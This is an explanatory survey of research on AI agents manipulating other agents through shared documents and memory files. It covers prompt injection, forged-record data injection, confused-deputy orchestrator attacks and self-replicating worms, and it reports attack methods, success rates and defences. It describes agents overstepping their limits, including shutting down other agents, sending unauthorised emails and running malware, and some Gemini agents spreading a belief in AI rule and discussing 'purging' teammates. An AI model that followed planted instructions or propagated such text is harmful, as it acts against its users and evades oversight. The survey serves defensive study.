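# How AI Agents Manipulate Other AI Agents Through Shared Documents and Workspaces

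## How one agent's writing comes to steer another

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a file editor. Companies and individuals now run many agents side by side, and these agents leave text for others to find in drives, code repositories, wikis, message boards and marketplace listings. Any place where one agent writes and another later reads is a shared workspace. Most of the text there is useful, and agents could hardly divide up work without it. But some of it leads the agent that reads it to act in ways that the people it works for never wanted.

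### One shared note

Suppose agent A finishes a market summary and saves a note about it in a company drive. Agent B works for someone else in the same company, who asks it to prepare slides from the week's material. B's software first assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives when it decides what to do next. At the start, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. In this case, the model responds with a call to the file-reading tool. The tool fetches A's note, and the software adds it to the context and sends the whole text back to the model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, which repeats until the model gives a final answer.

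On the next pass, the model's context contains both the user's request and the note, and the model chooses its next step based on both. If the note contains a sales figure, the model puts it in the slides. If the note also contains an instruction to send the slides to an outside address, that instruction is also in the context, a little below the user's request.

A can steer B without the two ever exchanging a message. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) models offices in which each agent has a private workspace and private memory, and the agents are linked only by the documents they routinely pass on. For example, Alice's agent receives a report and writes a handoff document, which Bob's agent then reads. The effect can also outlast the document, because many agents keep a memory file that they reload into their context in later sessions and often treat as instructions. Once B has copied a line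 from A's note into its memory file, deleting the note doesn't remove the line from B's memory.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software can keep code separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Developers mark parts of that sequence with role tags (system, user, tool output) and train the model to obey text in some roles and only use the content of text in others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these tags determine which role the model internally assigns to text. The researchers trained "role probes", simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the tags' effect on those activations. They then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in tool tags.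 Across four models, the probes still gave this text a 76 to 88 percent probability of being the user's, because its style outweighed the tag. Stating in the text that a passage came from the user also raised that probability.

The probe readings also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file using a command planted in a webpage, the attack worked 2 percent of the time when the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70 percent of the time when it scored the command as most like user text. All four probed models are open and modest in size, so the mechanism is less certain for the largest closed models.

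Models' behavior suggests that the boundary between instructions and data is weak rather than absent. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) gave ten open models identical malicious instructions through different channels. The five models built for tool use followed the instructions 53.3 percent of the time when they appeared in a tool's description, but 6.7 percent when they appeared in a tool's output, which is where a fetched note arrives. Resistance also varies considerably between models. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the attack on 119 of the 132 tasks where planted text compromised GPT-5.2, usually by ignoring the text and finishing the job. But on legal work, its resistance dropped sharply when the malicious instruction looked like an ordinary workflow step, as a lot of legitimate text in a shared workspace does.

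### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means changing another agent's behaviour through planted instructions, false information, impersonation or pressure, rather than through honest evidence or legitimate authority. Whether influence counts as manipulation depends on the method, not the size of the effect. If agent A's note contains a true sales figure, agent B may completely change its slides in response, but A has not manipulated B. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats much influence between agents as benign or desirable, such as when agents negotiate a mutually beneficial deal or correct each other's behaviour.

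Outside instructions can also be legitimate. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe, and so authorises the steps in it within the scope of that job. If B's user had asked it to apply the formatting rules in A's note, B would be right to follow those rules but still wrong to send the slides outside the company. The same sentence can therefore be a proper order or an attack depending on who authorised it, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

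### Four routes

Planted instructions are the best-known route. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent named Ash worked from a shared "constitution" that contained planted instructions in the guise of holidays, each with its own rules of conduct. Ash tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a Discord server and sent unauthorised emails. It also gave the link to another agent, although neither the document nor anyone in the chat had asked for that. (A self-replicating prompt, by contrast, carries the order to copy it.)

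False facts can steer an agent without any instruction. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that carries out exactly the steps its user wanted but pays the wrong person because an attacker supplied the account number. How readily a model accepts false data can depend on where the data appears. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 accepted none of the false data when it appeared as plain text in the prompt, but all of it when a tool returned it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed practically no difference between the two cases.

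An agent can gain influence by impersonating another sender, which is easy wherever a sender's name is just more text. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns of sender fields that no cryptographic signature ties to the real sender. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) sets out a warning label for messages from other agents, but two of the three agent programs it covers do not pass the sender's identity to the receiving agent. The label therefore had to carry a fixed placeholder, which in one program was the word "user". *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) found that model names also affect influence. Swapping the names shown beside a group of subagents gave a risky subagent more sway over the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, all the way through to execution.

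Pressure works by worsening the consequences of refusing, and precedent works by exploiting an agent's tendency to stay consistent. Smith and colleagues gave one agent tools for making trouble for a second agent that had to approve its requests. Telling the first agent to coerce raised approvals by an average of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 31.2 points for deception. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed the same opinion to different sources and found that models committed to it far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement. The effect was large in older models and much weaker in the five newer ones. This matters for memory files because a line that someone else adds to one is presented to the agent as its own past judgement.

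### Forged data inside a genuine record

Choi and colleagues show how far a forged label can go. They split an agent's context into instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. In an email, the sender field is trusted, because the mail service fills it in, and the body is untrusted, because anyone can write it. An attacker can only add material $D_A$ to the untrusted part. Ordinary prompt injection succeeds when the model responds as if that material were among its instructions:

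$$\text{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A,\,(D_T, D_U))$$

Agent data injection, the attack that Choi and colleagues introduce, succeeds when the model responds as if the material were trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I,\,(D_T \| D_A,\,D_U))$$

The agent goes on doing what its user asked, with the attacker's values in place of the real ones.

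The attack imitates the punctuation that separates one record from the next, such as brackets, colons and quotation marks. The attacker types similar characters into the body of an email so that it seems to end and a second email, from a sender the attacker chooses, seems to begin. An ordinary parser would treat this as one email with a strange body, but a language model often reads it as two, even when the mail software has altered the characters to make them harmless. Across six models, the attack worked 31.3 to 43.3 percent of the time on records in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3 to 100 percent of the time on webpage structure.

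Defences against prompt injection mostly miss this attack because it contains no instruction to detect. Against the best-defended agents, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on products in use. With the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a comment on a public code repository could pass for one by the project's maintainer and lead the agent to run harmful commands. The attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data, but Choi and colleagues think that is easy to find out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

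### Redirecting the work

Some of the messages that agents in a team exchange are about the work itself, such as progress updates, error messages and reports that a step is done. An orchestrator reads these and decides which agent acts next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks that exploit these messages. In the simplest case, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The attacker has put a fake error message in the file to make it seem that the file will open only if it is run as a program. The file-reading agent passes this message on as the result of its work. The orchestrator, which is supposed to find ways around errors, then hands the file to the agent that runs code.

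Computer scientists call this pattern the confused deputy. A component with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of an outsider, whose request then looks like the output of a trusted agent. Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Malicious webpages got harmful code to run in 45 to 64 percent of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. Established prompt injections succeeded in 0 or 1 percent of attempts wherever the researchers measured them. A refusal by one agent did not reliably stop the attack. In one run, the coding agent declined to write the harmful program, so the file-browsing agent wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

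The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so these rates are out of date. The weakness in the design is less dated, because an orchestrator has to pay attention to error reports to be of much use.

### When a peer makes the request

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) is the study people cite on whether a model is more likely to obey a request when another agent makes it. The researchers tried to get 18 models, current in July 2025, to install malware on a test machine. Seventeen models (94.4 percent) ran the malware when the request went directly to an agent with terminal access. Fifteen (83.3 percent) ran it when the request was hidden as white text in a document that such an agent retrieved for an innocent user. All 18 ran it when one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that had terminal access.

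Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Only Llama 4 had withstood the direct request, and only Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had withstood the document, so the contrast with requests from another agent rests on three models. A model counted as vulnerable after a single success in up to 18 tries. The system prompts were minimal, and in the main experiments the agent that ran the commands had full access to a terminal. The second agent's sole job was to execute what the first one sent, and the command reached it without the persuasive text that might have given the attack away. Either of these could explain why a model complied, even if it had no special trust in other agents.

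No direct rerun on 2026 models seems to have appeared, and the closest later evidence is mixed. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that always refused the test tasks when it worked alone but almost never refused them inside a multi-agent system. The suggested reason is that an orchestrator splits a job into pieces, none of which shows the purpose of the whole. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that a message is labelled as coming from a teammate. Models gave up correct answers about as often when the teammate's wrong answer was presented as unverified tool output, or with no source, as when it was attributed to the teammate. However, the test used factual questions rather than dangerous commands. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract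 a secret from agents in a group chat mostly failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the two others did not repeat it, though the samples were tiny. On balance, the loss of warning signs as a request passes between agents looks like a better explanation than deference to peers.

### Where the influence starts

In most of these experiments, a human attacker writes the malicious text and the agents only pass it on. But an agent can also steer another in pursuit of its own task. Smith and colleagues had two research agents share a forum, a leaderboard and a file workspace, and instructed one to persuade the other to take up an unproductive line of research. Switches of this kind became 21 percentage points more common. Because the experimenters ordered the attempt, the result shows that agents can do this, but not whether they would do it without being told to.

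Agents can find each other's work in a shared workspace without being told to look for it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents interdependent tasks and a shared scratch store, but didn't tell them that other agents existed. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra accessed each other's stored work in all 50 runs. Deleting one routine line about checking the workspace again before submitting reduced that to 1 run in 50. Using another agent's results is not manipulation, but a false result would reach other agents the same way.

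One agent can also mislead another without anyone intending it. Gong and colleagues studied 2,667 cases in which a model could answer correctly from its own evidence. A good-faith message from an earlier agent led the model to answer wrongly in 297 of them (11.1 percent), and the share reached 32 percent in the worst pairing of model and task. In 77 of the 82 cases they checked by hand, the model had copied the earlier agent's specific mistake. Good-faith errors are a borderline case of manipulation, because the information is false but nobody planted it. Discarding all of the earlier agents' messages would not solve the problem, because they often help a model succeed where it would otherwise have failed.

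Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell where an agent's manipulative writing originated. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and classified 18.28 percent of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Some of those posts were attempts to harvest passwords or to get the agents reading them to run commands on their own machines. A person may have dictated any one of these posts, or an agent may have written it for its own purposes or picked it up from another post.

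## Text that makes agents copy it: from email worms to infected memory files

An instruction planted in one place normally reaches only the agents that read it there, and its author has to plant it elsewhere to reach others. A self-replicating prompt also includes an instruction to copy the text to a place where more agents will read it. Researchers call such text a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. In every experiment below, the agents only passed on text that was written by researchers playing the attacker, or by an AI system the researchers had told to write it.

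### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi introduced Morris II in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) and named it after the worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that draft replies using old messages. Incoming mail goes into a searchable store. When the assistant drafts a reply, its software looks up related messages and adds them to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A hostile email can therefore reach the model without anyone opening it.

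For the attack to work, the model must then copy the hostile text into its own output (replication), do what the attacker wanted (the payload), and send the output to someone whose assistant will store it in turn (delivery). Delivery took no extra effort here because an email assistant already sends mail. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated two payloads, sending spam and extracting personal data, with Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA.

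They later added a detector that checks whether an assistant's output resembles its input too closely, since a worm has to copy itself to spread. It caught all the worms in their tests and raised false alarms 1.5 percent of the time. A worm that the assistants reword as they pass it on would presumably be harder to catch this way.

*Prompt Infection* (2024), by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, extended the idea from email to teams of agents that message each other directly. One agent reads a poisoned document and passes the text down the team, and each agent contributes what its tools allow. For instance, an agent with access to private records can add them to the message, and an agent that can run code can send them out. Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their proposed defence, which labels each message as coming from another agent, helped mainly when combined with other safeguards.

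Both studies used test systems the researchers had built themselves, with models now long out of date. Neither attack targeted the files from which an agent reloads its standing instructions. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant, because its influence ends once the software stops retrieving the hostile email.

### A worm in the agent's own instructions

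Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each copy keeps a few text files that describe the agent's character and working rules. At the start of every session, OpenClaw inserts these files into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's context. It does not check who wrote them, and the agent can edit them.

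The infection starts with a message in a group chat. For example, an infected agent might welcome a newcomer and ask it to add some set-up steps to its rules file. If the newcomer agrees, the text enters the file in two places. One copy runs whenever a new session starts, and the other is an instruction to pass the text on when the agent talks in a shared channel. The agent then spreads the worm by following its own configuration, without further action from the attacker.

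The text could arrive directly in a message, on a webpage that the infected agent recommended, or inside a "skill", an add-on package that agents install from a public marketplace. The payloads collected information about the computer, used up its resources, or fetched new instructions from the attacker's server. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on five models. A trial counted as a success only if the text entered the rules file, ran after a restart, and then appeared in the agent's response to an ordinary request.

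That happened in 63 percent of trials. The rate was 84 percent for Minimax-M2.5, 78 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56 for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40 for Kimi-K2.5. Skills were the most effective route at 82 percent, compared with 55 for direct messages and 51 for webpages. For all these figures, the infected agent had up to three attempts on each target, each with up to eight turns of conversation. On the first attempt alone, the rate was 22 percent for Kimi-K2.5 and 54 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

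An agent can spread the worm without carrying out its payload. Kimi-K2.5 saved the text in 65 percent of trials and passed it on in 55 percent, but ran the payload in only 48 percent, often because it later refused the command. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers, and an owner who looks only for harmful commands would miss them.

In 90 trials that followed infected agents through five restarts, no agent removed the text from its rules file. The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops from one agent to the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through webpages and 3.0 through direct messages. A skill or webpage gives every victim the same copy, but each agent has to retype a message, and the wording softened along the way. For example, a "coordinator directive" might become a "peer suggestion".

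The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, but less often. A skill-based version succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91 percent on OpenClaw. Hermes scans new skills for suspicious patterns, and the scanner blocked all the original payloads but none of the reworded ones. Hermes also loads only a short description of each skill at the start, so the hostile part is not loaded until a conversation calls for the skill.

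Zhang and colleagues first tested written warnings, using wording that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate on four models from 65 to 55 percent. A statement that outside content is data and never instructions lowered it to 53 percent, and an explicit rule against changing configuration files at outsiders' request lowered it to 37 percent. When that rule failed, it was mostly because the model read the warning and the worm in the same file, gave them equal weight, and followed the worm's more concrete steps.

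Restricting shell commands stopped every payload from running, but the worm's text still entered the rules file in 75 percent of trials and travelled onward in 70 percent, because OpenClaw's file-editing tool doesn't use the shell. Running every tool in a sandbox, a sealed environment that the software discards after the session, stopped the worm completely because no change reached the real rules file. The sandbox would presumably also discard changes the owner wanted. Of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files the researchers could analyse, three restricted commands and none turned on the sandbox.

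### Why reading can be riskier than writing

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, looked for the same weakness in three open-source agent programs, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. They built a tool that analyzes a program's source code to trace which stored files end up in the model's context. It found 31 such files that an agent can write to. The programs load 5 of them into the system prompt and 26 into the user prompt, where the model normally finds the request to carry out.

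Placing text in the user prompt matters because models learn in training to treat the user's turn as a direct order and the system prompt more as background. Text in the user prompt also tends to come last, just before the model responds. Zha and Wang found that models in all three programs obeyed hostile text more often when it was in the user prompt. They report the rates only as "high" and "lower" and leave the figures to a later version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

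The worm relied on a heartbeat, a timer that periodically wakes the agent to check a task file and do whatever is due. Once hostile text is in that file, the next heartbeat presents it to the model as work to be done, with no person involved. If the agent reports its work in a shared channel, other agents read the report and may save parts of it in their own task files. Starting from one message, the worm travelled three hops on each program and three hops through a chain that mixed the programs. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied every time, but both are small models from earlier generations.

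From this Zha and Wang draw a general point about security. In conventional systems, reading a file mainly threatens secrecy, while writing to one threatens the system's integrity. An agent can lose its integrity by reading, because the text it reads helps determine what it does next. A poisoned file that no model ever loads does nothing. In simplified notation, the sequence they warn of is

$$W_f \rightarrow R_f \rightarrow A$$

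Here $W_f$ is a write of attacker-influenced text to a file $f$, $R_f$ is a later read that brings the file into the model's context, $A$ is a high-risk action such as sending a message or editing a memory file, and each arrow means "is followed by". Each step may be legitimate by itself, so ordinary permissions do little good unless they are severe. When the researchers turned off messaging in one program, the worm could not spread but stayed in the agent, and turning off file writing had the opposite effect. Only turning off both prevented the worm from spreading and persisting, but that also prevented the agent from doing its job.

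Their defence, RTW-A, controls the order of events instead. For any one file, the model may read it any number of times before suspect text enters it, but not afterwards:

$$\pi_f(T) \in R_f^{*}\,W_f^{*}$$

In this formula, $\pi_f(T)$ is the part of the agent's activity log that concerns file $f$, and the asterisks mean "any number of times". In practice, the software does not load a suspect file while the agent still has high-risk powers. A separate program may still inspect the file, as long as it returns only a result such as "valid" or "invalid" and not the text itself.

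This rule can't help when hostile text comes directly from outside, such as in an email, so the software lets the agent read it but then withdraws the agent's high-risk powers. RTW-A also locks the main configuration files and allows only fixed-format entries into trusted memory. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the software detects every read and treats everything the model writes after reading suspect text as suspect. In tests on one of the programs, RTW-A blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated.

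This defense could slow assistants considerably. Under the strict definitions, any unvetted outside text contaminates the model, and sending a message counts as a high-risk action. After reading an incoming email, an assistant could not reply until an outside check cleared the assistant. Zha and Wang report that ordinary work continued in their tests, but they have not yet published measurements of the slowdown. Users probably care more about how often such checks would interrupt a busy assistant than about the theorem.

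### Private assistants and ordinary documents

A worm can easily spread from an infected agent through a shared chat. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested whether one could spread without a shared chat, among the private assistants described in the previous section, which are linked only by the documents their users exchange. For this to happen, an assistant has to read a poisoned report, save the report's hostile goal in its memory file, and later copy the text into a new document when its user asks for something unrelated. Another user's assistant then has to read that document and do the same.

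Assistants summarise and rephrase what they read, so the attack text degrades each time they copy it. To avoid this in the main experiments, the researchers gave the attacker a web service. The hostile memory contained an instruction to send each new document through the service, which inserted a clean copy of the attack text. The assistant's memory then had to preserve only the goal and that instruction. The experiments used OpenClaw, which lets agents contact public websites by default.

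*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the agent is still what replicates the attack, since it writes the goal into its draft and starts the upload. That is true, but the service repairs the text at every hop, so the results show how far a worm can travel with the attacker's continuing help. Without those repairs, the text would probably not get as far.

An AI search agent, with some human guidance, wrote a separate attack template for each of four models. The researchers then tested the unchanged templates with new goals in 36 simulated settings, such as customer support, healthcare operations and party planning. Each setting had 3 to 12 assistants and one poisoned document. The goals ranged from making the assistants prefer Coca-Cola to making them repeatedly run the attacker's software.

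| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Chance that a clean assistant took up the goal on reading an infected document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

With every model, an assistant that read an infected document usually took up the goal. The worm's spread was limited because clean assistants came across infected documents in only 18 to 55 percent of their reads, depending on the model. Infected assistants often left the worm's text out of what they wrote. Many chains of infection stopped only because the simulation ended. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, the worm reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100 percent of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.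 The longest chains had eight hops.

The worm spread very unevenly. In the larger simulations, 53 percent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active fifth accounted for 69 percent of all transmissions. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Even after its owner wipes its memory, an assistant can catch the worm again from a document still in circulation.

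The uneven spread also helps defenders, who could screen the most widely read documents first. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also suggests limiting access to a list of permitted websites, which would cut off the attacker's service, and checking what enters memory. An off-the-shelf classifier, used to check whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, flagged every infected memory from the main attack and 4 of 24 harmless ones.

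Finding a working template was expensive for the stronger models, taking 4,002 test runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped the search for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second hop. They expect attacks on better models to be more expensive but still possible, and note that the search against Luna had looked similarly unpromising at a comparable stage.

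### When a worm spreads and when it dies out

Whether a worm takes hold depends on how many others each infected agent goes on to infect, a number that epidemiologists call $R$. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an infected agent writes 4 documents before someone cleans it up. For each document, 3 clean agents read it, and each reading has a 10 percent chance of infecting the reader:

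$$R = 4 \times 3 \times 0.10 = 1.2$$

On average, each round of infections is then 20 percent larger than the last, and the tenth round has about six times as many infections as there were at the start. If the chance of infection is only 5 percent, $R$ falls to 0.6. One infected agent then leads to an average of $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$ infections, including itself, and the worm dies out.

A defence can therefore stop an outbreak without making any agent immune. In the same example, letting only 2 agents read each document instead of 3 lowers $R$ from 1.2 to 0.8, which is also enough.

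An $R$ above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, because a worm that starts with one agent may have bad luck early on. Let $q$ be the probability that it dies out. Each of the 12 readings in the example either fails or starts a new line of infections that itself dies out with probability $q$. If the readings are independent, then

$$q = (0.9 + 0.1q)^{12}$$

and $q$ is about 0.66. Even with $R$ at 1.2, roughly two worms in three would fizzle out, so an attacker would do well to plant several copies.

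In its larger simulations, *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured an $R$ of 1.3 to 2.1 for agents infected early. $R$ later fell below 1 as the worm ran out of clean agents to infect. Zhang and colleagues calculated higher values, from 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 to 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5, by multiplying each model's success rate by five contacts per round. From these values, they projected that if owners cleaned 5 percent of infected agents each round, about 95 percent of OpenClaw agents would end up infected even with Kimi-K2.5. If owners cleaned half of the infected agents each round, 37 to 58 percent of all agents would still end up infected, depending on the model.

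These projections deserve less weight than the trials behind them. The five contacts are an assumption, and the success rates come from quiet test channels where little else competed for an agent's attention. All agents in the model are also equally connected, although transmission in the document experiments was highly concentrated. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages dilute the attack and people may notice it.

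### Mind viruses

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a much less alarming conclusion in *Mind Viruses*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it persuade others to adopt it. Their agents resembled OpenClaw's. Each had a memory file and a file called SOUL.md, which it could edit and which the software loaded into the system prompt.

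In the main experiment, two agents exchanged messages for ten turns and then lost everything except their files. Infected agents then met new ones, for up to ten hops. The researchers used a language model to write candidate texts, kept those that spread best and had the model revise them, over many generations.

Some texts carried a belief, which tended to change as agents passed it along. After several hops, a message about AI rights had lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that take one another seriously. Another message, which promoted American dominance, turned into a remark about the hardware the agents ran on. The more stable texts included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

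Other texts led agents to take one of four actions: write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete files from a home directory, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four kinds of text spread steadily. The first infected agent passed them on in 61 percent of meetings, and later agents did so in 55 percent when the text was in SOUL.md. When an agent had saved the text in some other file, the rate fell to 17 percent, usually because the agent never brought up the subject at its next meeting.

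This result is compatible with Zha and Wang's finding that the system prompt was the weaker position. Zha and Wang compared two kinds of file that the software loads automatically, while Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a file that the software always loads with files that the agent has to open for itself. Automatic loading matters most, and a file's position in the context may matter next.

In a second experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to spread by private message. A love of whales spread through teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began designing software to translate whale calls. A belief that AI should rule over humans spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Some of the converted Gemini agents wrote the belief into files that load at start-up, and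 they often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not adopted it. More dangerous actions were rare.

Models also varied widely in how susceptible they were to the action texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them even when one was already in its own SOUL.md. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread the texts less, mostly because leftover tasks distracted them.

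Papadopoulos and colleagues added a one-paragraph warning to SOUL.md explaining that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. With the warning in place, the action texts stopped spreading. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its own file. The researchers then tried to breed texts that could overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop.

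Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. A mind virus takes a lot of effort to develop and often fails on other models. Harmful ones also have to overcome the training that makes models refuse other harmful requests. Attackers have simpler options, too. Where agents share one computer, taking over a single agent may be enough, and on a social network anyone can post the same message a thousand times. This argument is weaker inside a company where an attacker can reach the agent with valuable permissions only through a chain of other agents. The researchers acknowledge this and expect the risk to grow as such arrangements become common.

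### Why the results differ

A paragraph of advice stopped the mind viruses completely, but the best warning tested against AgentWorm still let 37 percent of attacks through. The wording may be one reason for the difference. The successful warning mentions requests to pass something on, which every such worm needs to make. The OpenClaw warnings covered untrusted content and configuration files but not copying. Neither team tested the other's warning, though doing so would take little work.

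The way the text travels probably matters as well. A mind virus has to persuade its target in open conversation, and the request to spread it is explicit. An agent that installs a skill thinks it is doing routine set-up work. Even with the strongest OpenClaw warning, attacks through skills succeeded half the time, compared with 25 percent for webpages and 35 percent for direct messages. The documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* told assistants to run new files through a service but did not ask them to contact another agent. It is far from clear that an assistant warned about self-spreading ideas would recognise those instructions as one.

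The studies also tested different models. Papadopoulos and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found the strongest resistance in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main trials of AgentWorm and the document worm included no Claude or Gemini models. Attackers also put in different amounts of effort, with about 150 texts evolved to get past the warning and 4,002 test runs against GPT-5.6 Luna.

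The claim that worms are easy to stop is therefore well supported for worms that spread by open persuasion, at least against the attacks tried so far. It is much less well supported for worms that travel in add-ons and work documents. For those, the better evidence favours controls outside the model, such as the sandbox that kept AgentWorm out of the rules file.

### Worms outside tests

Nobody appears to have recorded a self-replicating prompt spreading through a chain of agents outside a test. The closest report from a major developer came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses in the company's models before release. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the announcement, an attacker of this type found self-replicating injections in June, during the training of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had made copying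 part of the task, so the worms didn't arise on their own.

In the simplest case, a user asked the assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email told the assistant to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the same instructions to any assistant that read it. This worm spreads through the email thread and needs no memory file. The model was based on GPT-5.4-mini, but CBINEWS also describes a longer attack through Slack messages that worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks it trains future models to resist. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls.

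People have tried to start worms in public. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 meant to spread something like a mind virus. A few accounts wrote most of them. In one campaign, accounts asked agents to post in a particular forum, repeat the full invitation each time and save the rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted at almost exactly the same times produced most of the campaign's traffic. Some other agents reposted the invitation, but they stopped when the seven accounts did.

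A mock religion called Crustafarianism did slightly better, and activity continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md with a version containing the creed, but other agents shared the command in fewer than ten posts. Some of its popularity may also have come from people who found it funny.

When the researchers built their own copy of Moltbook, the evolved texts failed there too. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and reposts diluted the text. The one moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, used an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md directly, as an ordinary computer virus would.

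The Moltbook search covered public posts up to 18 March 2026, so it could not have found a worm in private documents. It relied on keywords typical of open attempts, so it would also have missed a worm disguised as routine office work. The document worm was built to look like ordinary work, and in *Share-Borne AI Virus* the software that ran the assistants did not check by default what they saved to memory.

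## Code repositories where a weak agent can set off a strong one

An agent that reads hostile text may be able to post a message that a more powerful agent treats as an order, so the text can do damage beyond the first agent without copying itself. This can happen on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because strangers can post on public projects there and some projects use agents to handle those posts.

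Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Either can start a workflow, a script that the maintainers have set up to run automatically. The workflow may start an agent and give it a token, which works like a password and determines what the agent can change.

### The agents on Google's repository

Google keeps the code for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) of Pillar Security, acting as the attacker, showed how a stranger could use one of the repository's agents to start another that was off limits to the public.

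Two pairs of agents had this weakness. In each pair, one agent dealt with the public and the other accepted instructions only from trusted accounts. Google added the second pair the weekend after Lisichkin found the weakness in the first.

| Agent | Who could start it | What it read | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Anyone, by opening a pull request | The pull request | View, label and comment on pull requests |
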